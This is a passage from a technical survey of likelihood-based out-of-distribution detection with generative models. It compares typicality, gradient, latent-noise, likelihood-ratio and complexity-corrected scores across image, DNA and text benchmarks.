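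Larger batches help only if the OOD images have a different average likelihood. As an OOD batch grows, its average −log p converges to the entropy of Q plus the divergence of Q from the model, by the entropy identity given earlier. If that sum equals H, no batch size is enough to detect the OOD images. This nearly happened with a Glow model trained on CelebA. The average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was even closer to H than that of new faces, so no threshold could reject the CIFAR-10 images and accept the faces.

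The result also depends on the model. With PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, the test flagged about 1% of NotMNIST batches at every batch size, no more than its false alarm rate. With a variational autoencoder, it flagged 99% of them at M = 2.

### Typical likelihood, unfamiliar input

The earlier construction on circles, which hides an alternative from any test based on log p, also works on spheres in 3,072 dimensions. An input whose coordinates all equal 1 would be a blank image of a single brightness if the coordinates were pixel values. Its squared length is exactly 3,072, so its typicality statistic is 0 and it counts as more typical than almost any draw from P. Multiplying this input by a random factor, chosen so that its length has the same distribution as the length of a draw from P, gives a distribution of blank images that a typicality test cannot distinguish from P at any batch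 size.

Real alternatives rarely match the distribution of log p exactly, but they can come close enough for the test to miss them. In *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) applied the two-sided statistic to single images, using a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10. FaceScrub is another collection of celebrity faces, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

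| OOD images | AUROC, low likelihood | AUROC, two-sided |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.001 | 0.998 |
| Single-colour images | 0.024 | 0.963 |
| SVHN | 0.083 | 0.845 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.582 | 0.576 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.663 | 0.585 |
| FaceScrub | 0.646 | 0.472 |
| CelebA | 0.621 | 0.458 |
| Random noise | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The two-sided test corrects the reversal on simple images but does worse than guessing on faces, where the low-likelihood test had modest success. Faces have likelihoods near the CIFAR-10 average, and these vary less than the likelihoods of CIFAR-10 images, which range from plain skies to cluttered scenes. A face is therefore often closer to the average than a CIFAR-10 image is. If both sets of log-likelihoods were normal with the same mean, a standard deviation only 12% smaller for faces would be enough to give an AUROC of 0.458.

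The wide spread of CIFAR-10 likelihoods also limits typicality even when its AUROC is fairly high. *The Signal in the Noise* reports an AUROC of 0.790 for single SVHN images, using a newer kind of flow trained on CIFAR-10. But in a combined ranking of the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images, the 150 least typical were mostly CIFAR-10 images with plain backgrounds, so a strict threshold would produce mostly false alarms.

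### Why this set?

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that the choice of the typical set is arbitrary, because other sets contain just as much of the probability. For example, if a coin lands heads 90% of the time, 1,000 flips will produce between 881 and 919 heads about 95% of the time. The sequences in this range form a typical set. But the flips will also produce at least 884 heads about 95% of the time. This second set consists of the most likely sequences, so accepting only this set means rejecting sequences with low likelihood.

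The two sets differ on a run of 1,000 heads, which is the most likely single sequence, about 10⁹⁵ times as likely as any particular sequence with 900 heads, but lies outside the typical set. Whether we should flag it depends on the alternative. If the other possible coin has two heads, the run is overwhelming evidence for that coin. If the other coin is fair, the run is about 10²⁵⁵ times less likely under that coin than under P, and flagging it would be absurd. Even if we know P perfectly, we cannot tell from it which of these coins to expect. The typical set also includes 900 heads followed by 100 tails, though nobody would believe that sequence came from independent flips.

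Typicality is therefore a reasonable choice when OOD inputs could score either too high or too low. This assumption about Q does not follow from the concentration of probability in the typical set.

Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath suggest that the test may also work on images because it corrects for errors in the model. In their earlier example of a million equally likely points, the model moved 1% of the probability to 10,000 outside points, which then had slightly higher likelihoods than the ID points. Typicality separates the two groups perfectly, because all the ID points share one likelihood and all the outside points share another.

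The correction works only if the error is visible in the likelihood. If the model had moved 1/101 of the probability instead of 1/100, every point would have the same likelihood, and no test based on likelihood could separate them.

An experiment by Nalisnick and colleagues fits this reading. They estimated H from images the model generated as well as from real ones. Using generated images is closer to the definition of the model's typical set, and with a perfect model the two estimates would agree. But the estimate from generated images gave better detection in only one comparison and equal or worse detection in the others. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, the test missed every NotMNIST batch of 10 or 25 when it used this estimate. The test works better when H reflects how the model scores real images, including the model's errors.

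### Gradients with respect to the model's parameters

A generative model can provide quantities other than the likelihood. *Approximations to the Fisher Information Metric of Deep Generative Models* (Dauncey, Holmes and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradient of log p(x) with respect to the model's parameters, which shows how training on x would change them. After training, the changes from familiar inputs should be small and roughly cancel out, while an unfamiliar input should produce larger changes.

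In the 3,072-dimensional example, suppose the model has one parameter, a mean μ shared by all coordinates. At μ = 0, the derivative of log p(x) with respect to μ is the sum of the coordinates. This sum has mean 0 and standard deviation 55 for draws from P, but it is 3,072 for the input of all ones. The gradient therefore easily detects an input that a typicality test misses. If each coordinate had its own mean, however, the gradient would be x itself, and its length would be the same as for an ordinary draw. The inputs a gradient can detect thus depend on how the model uses its parameters.

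Classical statistics measures the size of a gradient g by gᵀF⁻¹g, where F is the Fisher information matrix, the average of ggᵀ over draws from the model. This gives parameters with usually small gradients as much weight as the others. For a Glow with 44 million parameters, storing F would take about 7,700 terabytes. Dauncey and colleagues use an approximation:

1. Compute the squared length of the gradient separately for each layer of the network.
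2. On held-out ID images, fit a normal distribution to the logarithm of each layer's squared length.
3. For a new image, add up the negative log densities under these normal distributions, and flag high totals.

Treating layers separately matters because their gradients differ in size by orders of magnitude, so a few layers would otherwise dominate the total.

Unlike the density, the gradient also does not depend on the choice of coordinates. Changing coordinates adds a term to log p(x) that does not involve the parameters, so the gradient with respect to the parameters stays the same. Dauncey and colleagues calculated that describing colours by hue, saturation and value instead of red, green and blue changes the likelihoods of 20 CIFAR-10 images by between 0.18 and 1.76 bits per dimension. For comparison, the difference between SVHN and CIFAR-10 in the original Glow experiment was 1.075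 bits per dimension.

They compared the method with typicality on single images. For the diffusion model, both methods used one term of the bound on the likelihood.

| Model | ID data | OOD data | AUROC, typicality | AUROC, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.860 | 0.875 |
| Glow | CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.368 | 0.516 |
| Glow | ImageNet | CelebA | 0.286 | 0.300 |
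| Diffusion | CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.697 | 0.964 |
| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.901 | 0.557 |

Gradients fix the problem for a model trained on faces, but they still fail to detect single faces when the model is trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. With the diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10, they are also much worse than typicality at detecting house numbers. Dauncey and colleagues suggest that gradients work better with Glow because it has 1,353 layers, while the diffusion model has 276.

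They also question whether a detector trained on data as varied as CIFAR-10 should reject other natural images at all. This is a fair point about ImageNet, which contains many of the same animals and vehicles, but less so about images of faces, since CIFAR-10 has no class for them.

Batches of five show that the gradients do contain information about faces. For the Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against CelebA rises from 0.516 to 0.953, while typicality reaches only 0.474. A likely reason is that the gradients of ID images partly cancel when added together, whereas those of face images all point in similar directions.

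### Testing whether latent noise looks like noise

A flow maps each ID image to values that should look like independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. One image supplies 3,072 such values, enough for a statistical test without a batch. Nalisnick and colleagues had already tried a simple version, which checks only whether the mapped image lies about √3,072 from the origin, but its results were erratic. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, it flagged 96% of NotMNIST batches of two but no MNIST batches of any size.

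*The Signal in the Noise* examines the values in more detail. Its flow is continuous, meaning that it moves an image to its latent point along a smooth path instead of through a fixed series of layers. The method then computes two statistics:

- The Anderson–Darling statistic sorts the 3,072 values and measures how far their distribution is from a standard normal one, with extra weight on the tails. A wrong mean, spread or shape increases it.
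- The second statistic concerns order. A Fourier transform splits the values into frequencies, and the method divides the standard deviation of the power across frequencies by its mean. The ratio is about 1 for independent noise, and higher when a repeating pattern concentrates the power in a few frequencies.

The method converts each of its two statistics to a rank among held-out ID images and uses the rank that more strongly suggests the input is OOD. The input of all ones would fail because identical values do not look like draws from a normal distribution.

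| ID data | OOD data | AUROC, typicality | AUROC, noise test |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.688 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.656 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.986 |

The noise test improves on typicality in all five cases, although its result for single faces under a model trained on CIFAR-10 is still weak, at 0.671. On CIFAR-10 images with 19 kinds of artificial damage, its average AUROC is 0.85, compared with 0.69 for typicality. It detects heavy JPEG compression (0.97 against 0.44) and snow (0.96 against 0.61) much better, but reduced contrast worse (0.60 against 0.69). Fog is also difficult, at 0.64.

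Some of its false alarms occur because the flow fails to turn large plain areas into noise, even in ID images. These areas remain visible in the latent values, and the Anderson–Darling statistic flags them. In principle, the test also misses any input whose latent values have the right distribution and an ordinary spectrum but depend on each other in some other way, since no single statistic detects every form of dependence.

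### Likelihoods of parts of the input

Log p(x) is a single value for the whole input, so it can be ordinary even when one part of the input is unusual. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the likelihoods of many parts at once. A probabilistic circuit is a generative model that builds a distribution over many variables from distributions of single variables, which are held in its input nodes. Product nodes multiply distributions of separate groups of variables, and sum nodes take weighted averages of distributions. Each node therefore gives the probability of some subset of the variables.

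An example with two independent binary variables, each equal to 1 with probability 0.9, shows the advantage of checking the likelihood at each node separately. The outcomes (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have probability 0.09. If every (0, 1) becomes (1, 0) under Q, the distribution of log p does not change, so a typicality test cannot detect Q. But the first variable now equals 1 in 99% of cases, which raises the average likelihood at its node from 0.82 to 0.892.

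The test averages each node's likelihood over a batch and measures the distance between these averages and those expected under the circuit. Both the expected averages and the amount of random variation can be computed exactly from the circuit, so setting the threshold requires no held-out data.

Bhumika K and colleagues trained circuits on one class from each of five tables of data and treated the other classes as OOD. At a nominal false alarm rate of 5%, the results were:

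| Batch size | Power, typicality | Power, node test | False alarms, typicality | False alarms, node test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 4% | 5% | 4% |
| 10 | 35% | 72% | 5% | 7% |
| 100 | 61% | 99% | 9% | 9% |
| 1,000 | 85% | 100% | 75% | 18% |

The node test is useless on single inputs here but much stronger on batches of 100. Its advantage at a batch size of 10 is less certain, because in a separate comparison of node types, what appears to be the same configuration detects only 37% of batches of that size, about as many as typicality does.

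The false alarms increase with batch size because the circuit only approximates P. With a large enough batch of ordinary data, the test detects the difference and correctly rejects the hypothesis that the data came from the circuit. On MNIST digits at full resolution, the node test wrongly flagged 82% of ID batches of 1,000. Typicality has a high false-alarm rate in the table for a similar reason, since Bhumika K and colleagues gave it reference samples from the circuit. The procedure of Nalisnick and colleagues sets its threshold using held-out real data and would largely avoid this problem.

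The node test still cannot detect an alternative distribution that leaves the average likelihood at every node unchanged. If a circuit models independent fair coins with one input node each, every node's likelihood is the same whether the coins land heads or tails, so even a batch in which every coin lands heads passes the test. The method also handles only discrete variables so far, which rules out the continuous densities that flows assign to images.

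## Likelihood ratios with a second trained model

The tests in the previous section all rely on a single model of the ID data. A likelihood ratio adds a second model and subtracts one log-likelihood from the other:

r(x) = log p(x) − log p₀(x)

Low values of r suggest that an input is OOD. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, r is the most powerful test statistic when OOD inputs come from the distribution p₀, so choosing a second model means choosing an alternative hypothesis about how OOD inputs are distributed.

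As noted earlier, the subtraction also cancels the entropy that distorts plain likelihood. If M is the trained model of the ID data and M₀ the second model, the average ratio for OOD inputs is

E_Q[r(x)] = KL(Q‖M₀) − KL(Q‖M)

Replacing Q with P gives the average for ID inputs. The ratio therefore ranks the two groups correctly on average when M's advantage over M₀ is larger on ID inputs than on OOD inputs. It no longer matters whether the OOD inputs are simple or complex, as long as simplicity affects both models' likelihoods in the same way.

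### Separating background from content

Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, divide an input into a background part x_B and a semantic part x_S. In a picture of a shirt, the black surroundings are background and the shirt is semantic. They assume that the two parts are independent, so p(x) = p(x_B) p(x_S), and the ratio becomes

r(x) = [log p(x_B) − log p₀(x_B)] + [log p(x_S) − log p₀(x_S)]

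If both models describe the background equally well, the first bracket is zero and only the semantic part counts. Nobody has to mark which pixels are background, because the cancellation happens inside the sum. The method has four steps:

1. Train an autoregressive model on the ID data.
2. Copy the training data, and replace each value with a random one with probability μ. For images, the replacement is any of the 256 brightness levels.
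3. Train a second model with the same architecture on the copies. An optional penalty on large weights, with strength λ, makes this model cruder still.
4. Subtract the second model's log-likelihood from the first's, and flag low values.

The noise should destroy details such as sleeves and collars but preserve general statistics, such as how much of the image is black. Formally, the alternative hypothesis is that the input comes from a noisy version of the training data. Nobody expects such images in deployment, so the case for the method rests on the general statistics canceling in the ratio, not on the Neyman-Pearson lemma.

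### When the background does not cancel

A perfect model of the perturbed images would violate the equal-background assumption. With μ = 0.3, a pixel that is always black in clean images is black in only about 70% of the copies, so p₀ assigns black a probability of 0.70 at that pixel. If the ID model assigns it 0.99, the pixel adds log(0.99/0.70) ≈ 0.35 to the log ratio. An image with 600 such pixels then gets 70 more from its background than an image with 400, so its semantic part must score 70 lower before the detector flags it.

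If the ratio leaves some of the background uncancelled, the scores of images that are nearly all background would rise the most. Choi, Yoon and colleagues (*Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, 2021) applied the method to Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.001 on single-colour images and 0.002 on MNIST digits. They did not test why, but an uncancelled background would produce this result.

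A different problem arises when the independence assumption fails. The second bracket becomes log p(x_S | x_B) − log p₀(x_S | x_B), so the score for an object depends on its surroundings. Suppose the training photographs show ships only on water. A ship on a lorry may then get a low ratio, because the ID model has learned that ships appear with water, while the noise has kept the background model from learning this. The classifier might still label the ship correctly, in which case flagging it is a false alarm for anyone interested only in new classes.

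### Clothing, digits and house numbers

Ren and colleagues tested the method on images with PixelCNN++. Under the model trained on FashionMNIST, an image's log-likelihood had a correlation of 0.85 with its share of black pixels, which explains why the mostly black MNIST digits get such high likelihoods. The ratio raised the AUROC against MNIST from 0.091 to 0.996 in one run, and from 0.089 to 0.994 on average over ten runs. With CIFAR-10 as ID data and SVHN as OOD data, the AUROC rose from 0.095 to 0.931.

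Heat maps of each pixel's contribution supported their explanation. Black backgrounds contributed most of the likelihood, while the clothing and the strokes of the digits contributed most of the ratio. The clothes with the lowest ratios were ones with rare patterns, such as striped dresses.

The result also depends on how the networks behave away from their training data. Ren and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish clean clothing images from perturbed ones. In theory, this classifier estimates the same kind of ratio, but its AUROC against MNIST was only 0.455. Even changing how they scaled the pixel values fed to PixelCNN++ lowered the AUROC of the ratio from 0.994 to 0.936.

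### Bacteria discovered after the training data

Ren and colleagues based a second task on the practical problem of identifying the bacteria in a blood sample from fragments of DNA. They cite estimates that 60% to 80% of genomic sequences belong to bacteria that nobody has identified. A classifier trained on known bacteria would assign fragments from unidentified bacteria to the wrong group.

They used the year of discovery to separate ID from OOD data:

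- The ID classes are ten genera known before 2011, including *Salmonella* and *Staphylococcus*.
- Sixty genera discovered between 2011 and 2016 serve as OOD data for tuning.
- Sixty genera discovered after 2016 serve as OOD data for the final test. The ID test sequences come from the ten old genera but from genomes released after 2016.

Each input is a fragment of 250 letters, each A, C, G or T. The generative model is an LSTM, a recurrent network that predicts each letter from the ones before. Its likelihood depended heavily on GC-content, the share of letters that are G or C, which varies from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria.

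| Statistic | AUROC on the genera discovered after 2016 |
|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | 0.626 |
| Likelihood ratio, noise only | 0.732 |
| Likelihood ratio, noise and weight penalty | 0.755 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.634 |
| The same, averaged over 20 classifiers | 0.695 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.525 |

The ratio did best, but its AUROC of 0.755 is well below the near-perfect result on digits. This task is harder because the old and new genera are interleaved in the tree of bacterial relationships. The ratio's AUROC tended to be higher for genera that were genetically farther from the nearest training genus (correlation 0.57).

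The results differed widely between genera. For *Lelliottia*, a close relative of a training genus, the ratio scored only 0.535, while the 20 classifiers scored 0.866. For *Dietzia*, the ratio scored 0.796 and the classifiers 0.306. A laboratory that expects mostly close relatives of known bacteria might therefore prefer the classifiers, despite their lower average.

### How much noise to add

The ratio is useful only at intermediate values of the noise rate μ. At μ = 0, the second model learns the same distribution as the first, so the ratio is close to zero for every input. At μ = 1, the copies are pure noise and p₀ is the same for every image, so the ratio ranks images exactly as the plain likelihood does. ID data alone can't determine which intermediate value works well.

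Ren and colleagues chose μ and λ by measuring the AUROC on a different OOD set from the one in the final test. For FashionMNIST, they used NotMNIST letters. As a substitute for real OOD data, they also tried FashionMNIST images with 2% of the pixels randomly changed. The table shows results with λ = 100.

| Data used for tuning | μ = 0.1 | μ = 0.2 | μ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotMNIST letters | 0.414 | 0.777 | 0.798 |
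| Clothing with 2% of pixels changed | 0.989 | 0.851 | 0.857 |

Tuning on letters selects μ = 0.3, and tuning on altered clothing selects μ = 0.1. Both values work on MNIST, with AUROCs of 0.996 and 0.958 respectively. But the detector tuned on altered clothing does worse than guessing on letters, which suggests that the method is harder to tune than Ren and colleagues conclude. Tuning assumes that the OOD inputs in deployment will resemble those used for tuning, and here the choice of μ happened to matter less for digits than for letters.

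The assumption was more reasonable for the bacteria. Sequences from the same family are about 90% identical on average, so Ren and colleagues simulated new genera by changing 10% of the letters. Tuning on these simulated genera led to the same settings as tuning on real genera from 2011 to 2016.

The kind of perturbation matters as much as the amount. Choi and colleagues trained variational autoencoders on CIFAR-10 and used them to detect CelebA faces at different brightness levels. They compared background models trained on images with random noise and on blurred images:

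| Background model trained on | 0.2 times normal brightness | 0.6 times | Normal | 1.4 times | 1.8 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy images | 0.010 | 0.205 | 0.333 | 0.721 | 0.870 |
| Blurred images | 0.941 | 0.657 | 0.458 | 0.019 | 0.004 |

The two detectors fail at opposite ends of the brightness range, though every image shows a face and neither perturbation changes overall brightness. Someone who validated on dark faces would choose blurring, and the resulting detector would accept nearly all bright faces.

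### What the ratio cannot see

If a change to an input shifts log p and log p₀ by the same amount, the ratio stays the same. When the OOD inputs are ID inputs changed in this way, r has the same distribution under the alternative as under P, so its AUROC is 0.5.

Suppose an input has one background coordinate b and one semantic coordinate s. Under p, both follow N(0, 1). Under p₀, b also follows N(0, 1), but s follows a wider normal distribution with standard deviation 2. The ratio is

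r = log 2 − 3s²/8

which does not involve b at all. Moving b from 0 to 10 lowers both log-likelihoods by 50 and leaves r unchanged. A plain likelihood test would flag this input immediately, because b = 10 practically never occurs under P.

The cancellation that makes the method work therefore also makes it insensitive to changes in the features that cancel. Ren and colleagues show that their ratio is roughly independent of GC-content, as they wanted for detecting new genera. But if a fault in the sequencing machine changed only the GC-content of the fragments, it might be detectable from the likelihood but probably not from the ratio.

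### When subtraction helps

Li, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Resultant*, compare scores by the gap between their averages on ID and OOD inputs. Their calculation gives a simple condition for any score of the form log p(x) − b(x). Subtracting b changes the gap by

E_Q[b(x)] − E_P[b(x)]

so the gap widens only if b is higher on average for OOD inputs than for ID inputs. House numbers meet this condition when the ID data are CIFAR-10, because almost any image model gives house numbers a higher likelihood. When the ID data are SVHN and the OOD data are CIFAR-10, the condition fails. Li, Wang and colleagues point out that several published scores do worse than plain likelihood on this reversed pair, where likelihood is nearly perfect.

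A wider gap is not the same as a higher AUROC, however. If the scores are normally distributed,

AUROC = Φ(gap / √(σ_P² + σ_Q²))

where σ_P² and σ_Q² are the variances of the score on ID and OOD inputs. Suppose plain likelihood has a gap of 3,000 and the square root is 1,500. The AUROC is Φ(2) ≈ 0.977. If subtraction reduces the gap to 300 but the square root to 100, the AUROC rises to Φ(3) ≈ 0.999. Subtraction can therefore help even when the condition fails, provided that it removes enough of the variation that both models share.

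Subtracting a second model's log density can also make detection much worse. In the earlier example with P = N(0,1) and Q = N(2,1), the likelihood has an AUROC of 0.855. Subtracting the log density of N(−2,1), a guess at Q with its mean on the wrong side of 0, reduces this to 0.079. Choi and colleagues found a milder case with a variational autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST. Its likelihood detected SVHN with an AUROC of 0.999, but subtracting the log-likelihood of a noise-trained background model lowered this to 0.624.

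### A model of images in general

Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced the noise-trained model with one trained on 80 Million Tiny Images. The alternative is then an ordinary picture of any subject, which is closer to what most users mean by out-of-distribution than a noisy copy of the training data.

The collection may contain images like the ID data, but in theory this does no damage. Suppose a share w of the general distribution is P and the rest is Q, so p₀ = wp + (1 − w)q. Then

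p(x)/p₀(x) = 1 / (w + (1 − w) q(x)/p(x))

This falls as q(x)/p(x) rises, so it ranks inputs in the same order as the optimal ratio for Q. The animals and vehicles can therefore stay in the general collection.

Schirrmeister and colleagues trained each model on the general collection and then trained a copy further on the ID data. The table gives AUROCs with Glow as the ID model and two different denominators. LSUN contains photographs of rooms and other scenes.

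| ID data | OOD data | Likelihood | Ratio to general Glow | Ratio to general PixelCNN++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.088 | 0.939 | 0.166 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 0.693 | 0.892 | 0.168 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.517 | 0.668 | 0.534 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.492 | 0.528 | 0.542 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.983 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The cancellation fails badly in the last column because PixelCNN++ fits photographs like those in CIFAR-10 much better than Glow does, but has a smaller advantage on house numbers. Subtracting its log-likelihood therefore penalises the ID images most. With PixelCNN++ as both the ID model and the general model, the AUROC against SVHN was 0.944. The two models should therefore share an architecture, as well as modelling the background in the same way.

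Li, Wang and colleagues' condition fails on the reversed pair, SVHN against CIFAR-10. The general Glow gives SVHN images the higher likelihood, so subtracting its log-likelihood narrows the gap between the datasets, yet the AUROC rises to 1.000. The formula predicts this when the two models share most of their variation.

The general model helps little in separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. The optimal ratio might separate them well, since it would depend on the objects shown. But the objects account for so little of each trained model's log-likelihood that small errors in either model can easily hide the difference.

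### Refitting the model to the input

Each denominator so far represents a fixed distribution. Another approach fits a new model to each input and measures how much more likely the input is under that model than under the original.

*Likelihood Regret* (Xiao, Yan and Amit, 2020) does this with variational autoencoders. The encoder maps an image to a normal distribution over latent codes, and the quality of that distribution affects the bound on the log-likelihood. For each new image, the method keeps the decoder fixed, adjusts the encoder until the image's bound stops improving, and uses the improvement, called the regret, as the score. Suppose the bound rises from −1,520 to −1,500 for a shirt and from −1,300 to −1,220 for a digit. The digit has the higher likelihood, but its regret is 80 compared with 20 for the shirt, so the method rates it as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

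Adjusting the whole network to one image would make the ratio uninformative, because a large network can give almost any single image a very high likelihood. The alternative model instead keeps the same decoder and uses the best codes for that image. This model changes with each input, so the Neyman-Pearson lemma does not guarantee that the test is optimal.

The method raised the AUROC for FashionMNIST against MNIST from 0.165 to 0.999, and for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.161 to 0.876. It can miss unfamiliar images that the trained encoder already handles well. Scene images may be an example, since Choi and colleagues measured an AUROC of only 0.513 for regret on LSUN with CIFAR-10 as ID data.

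Kim, Shin and Kim, in *Locally Most Powerful Bayesian Test for Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Deep Generative Models* (2021), define the alternative as the model we would get by adding the new input to the n training examples and training again. Retraining for every input would take far too long, so they estimate the new parameters as

θ₁ = θ₀ + (1/n) H⁻¹ g

where θ₀ contains the original parameters, g is the gradient of log p(x) with respect to them, and H is the average matrix of second derivatives of −log p over the training data. To first order, the log-likelihood of x then improves by

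log p_θ₁(x) − log p_θ₀(x) ≈ (1/n) gᵀH⁻¹g

This is almost the gradient statistic gᵀF⁻¹g from the previous section, with H in place of the Fisher information F. We should therefore expect a refitted likelihood ratio and a gradient test to miss similar inputs. Choi and colleagues derive their score, ROSE, in much the same way, but use F and compute it separately for each layer.

The proof does not fully support the words "most powerful" in the title. Kim and colleagues show that, among small changes to the parameters, theirs maximises the chance that the likelihood ratio exceeds a given threshold. But this result holds for any input distribution, including the ID distribution, so their choice also maximises the false alarm rate at that threshold. The Neyman-Pearson lemma, by contrast, compares tests at equal false alarm rates.

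The experimental results are better evidence for the method. The table gives Kim and colleagues' AUROCs for variational autoencoders trained on CIFAR-10.

| OOD images | Noise-trained background | Likelihood regret | Bayesian test |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 0.193 | 0.875 | 0.931 |
| CelebA | 0.465 | 0.714 | 0.783 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.074 | 0.991 | 0.994 |
| Single-colour images | 0.258 | 0.974 | 1.000 |
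| Random noise | 1.000 | 0.994 | 1.000 |

Ren and colleagues' ratio scored 0.931 on SVHN with PixelCNN++ but 0.193 here. Xiao and colleagues suggest that such methods need a large difference in likelihood between the two image sets. Their autoencoder separated CIFAR-10 and SVHN by about 0.5 bits per dimension, compared with 1.4 for Glow and 1.2 for PixelCNN. But the low figures come from a paper that also proposes a rival method, and the older one may have been tuned less carefully.

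Refitting takes more computation than using a fixed background model. Kim and colleagues measured 0.30 seconds per image for likelihood regret, 0.11 seconds for their own test and 0.0125 seconds for the fixed background model. Refitting also doesn't work with every model. Choi and colleagues' score reached an AUROC of 0.995 when detecting MNIST with an autoencoder trained on FashionMNIST, but only 0.562 with Glow.

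### A language model before and after fine-tuning

A company that fine-tunes a language model on its own documents already has both models needed for a likelihood ratio. The pretrained model was trained on a vast range of text, and the fine-tuned model was trained further on the company's documents, which are the ID text. *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) uses the fine-tuned model as p and the pretrained one as p₀. The alternative is then human language in general. It includes the ID text, but as with the general image model, this does not matter in theory.

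They fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral without OOD text or class labels. The table gives AUROCs for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

| ID text | OOD text | Likelihood | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups forum posts | Sentences from film reviews | 0.008 | 1.000 |
| SNIPS voice commands of five types | Voice commands of two other types | 0.912 | 0.993 |
| CLINC150 requests of 150 types | Requests of other types | 0.821 | 0.917 |
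| Legitimate Enron emails | Spam emails | 0.721 | 0.991 |
| Legitimate text messages | Spam text messages | 0.960 | 0.866 |

The first row shows the same reversal as in images, but here it comes from short length rather than simplicity. The log-likelihood of a text is a sum of negative terms, one for each word or part of a word, so a short review sentence scores higher than a long forum post, whatever their subjects. Length affects both models' scores in this way, so subtracting one score from the other removes most of the effect.

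On CLINC150, a method that uses the class labels reached 0.982, well above the likelihood ratio's score. The labels, which cover 150 known types of request, evidently contain information about the boundaries of the ID data that fine-tuning on unlabelled text does not capture.

In the last row, the ratio makes detection worse. Zhang and colleagues explain that spammers misspell words to evade filters, so their messages do not look like ordinary language. The pretrained model also gives these messages a low likelihood, and subtracting it cancels some of the evidence. The result was even worse with the larger, 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, where the ratio reduced the AUROC from 0.957 to 0.810.

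Fine-tuning the denominator model on examples of spam fixed this, raising the AUROC of the 7-billion-parameter model from 0.866 to 1.000. This method needs labelled spam, and a support vector machine, a much simpler classifier, reached 0.997 with the same data. But the result directly shows that the denominator should model the kind of out-of-distribution inputs we expect.

They also tried to detect questions outside a model's speciality, using MetaMath, a version of Llama 2 fine-tuned to solve mathematical problems. School mathematics problems were the ID data, and the OOD data included general yes-or-no questions. The ratio for the question alone had an AUROC of 0.054, which means that it usually ranked ID and OOD questions in the wrong order. They then let MetaMath answer and computed the ratio for the answer given the question, which raised the AUROC to 0.716. When asked whether the United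 States has nuclear power plants, for instance, MetaMath divided the number of states with plants by 50 and concluded that there were 30 plants.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the poor result for questions to the questions being short and uninformative. That would explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one of 0.054. In the six examples they print, MetaMath gives every question a lower likelihood than the pretrained model does, and the drop is largest for the long mathematics problem. Fine-tuning seems to have made the model worse at predicting questions, and the drop in likelihood accumulates over a long problem. The ratio depends on the fine-tuned model fitting ID inputs better than the pretrained one does, so an engineer should check this on held-out ID text before using the ratio.

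## Correcting the likelihood for input complexity

The likelihood ratios in the previous section needed a second trained model or a refitted copy of the first. A lossless compressor such as PNG can replace the second model and needs no training. Serrà and colleagues proposed this after noticing that the images with the highest likelihoods also compress into the smallest files.

### Simple images get high likelihoods

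A Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 gave single-colour images the highest average likelihood of twelve image sets, followed by handwriting and clothing on plain backgrounds. Colourful photographs of traffic signs were near the bottom, and random noise came last.

One experiment varied complexity directly by averaging the pixels of random-noise images in square blocks. Blocks of 2 by 2 pixels leave a coarser pattern, while a block of 32 by 32 turns the whole image into one colour. The likelihood rose steadily as the blocks grew.

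Averaging also pulls the brightness towards mid-grey, so this experiment changes more than complexity. With the largest blocks, nearly all values are within five levels of the middle of the 256-level brightness range. Nalisnick and colleagues had already found that moving pixels towards mid-grey raises the likelihood. But the single-colour images in the first comparison had random colours, many of them far from grey, and they still scored highest.

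Across all the image sets, likelihood under models trained on CIFAR-10 correlated with compressed size at between −0.90 and −0.96, depending on the model and compressor. For models trained on FashionMNIST, the correlation was between −0.75 and −0.78. Noise and single-colour images are extreme on both measures, so including them strengthens the correlation. But *The Signal in the Noise* found that both likelihood and typicality depend strongly on PNG file size even within CIFAR-10.

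Osada, Takahashi and Nishide (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood of Normalizing Flow and Image Complexity*, repeated the experiment with real photographs, which they simplified by averaging or made more complex by adding noise. In all five kinds of flow they tested, simpler images landed closer to the origin of the latent space, where the density is highest. They suggest that this also explains why images of house numbers often land at the same distance from the origin as CIFAR-10 images, so that a typicality test in latent space fails to detect them. The experiments are better evidence than their mathematical argument, which gives only an upper bound and so is consistent with this behaviour but doesn't imply it.

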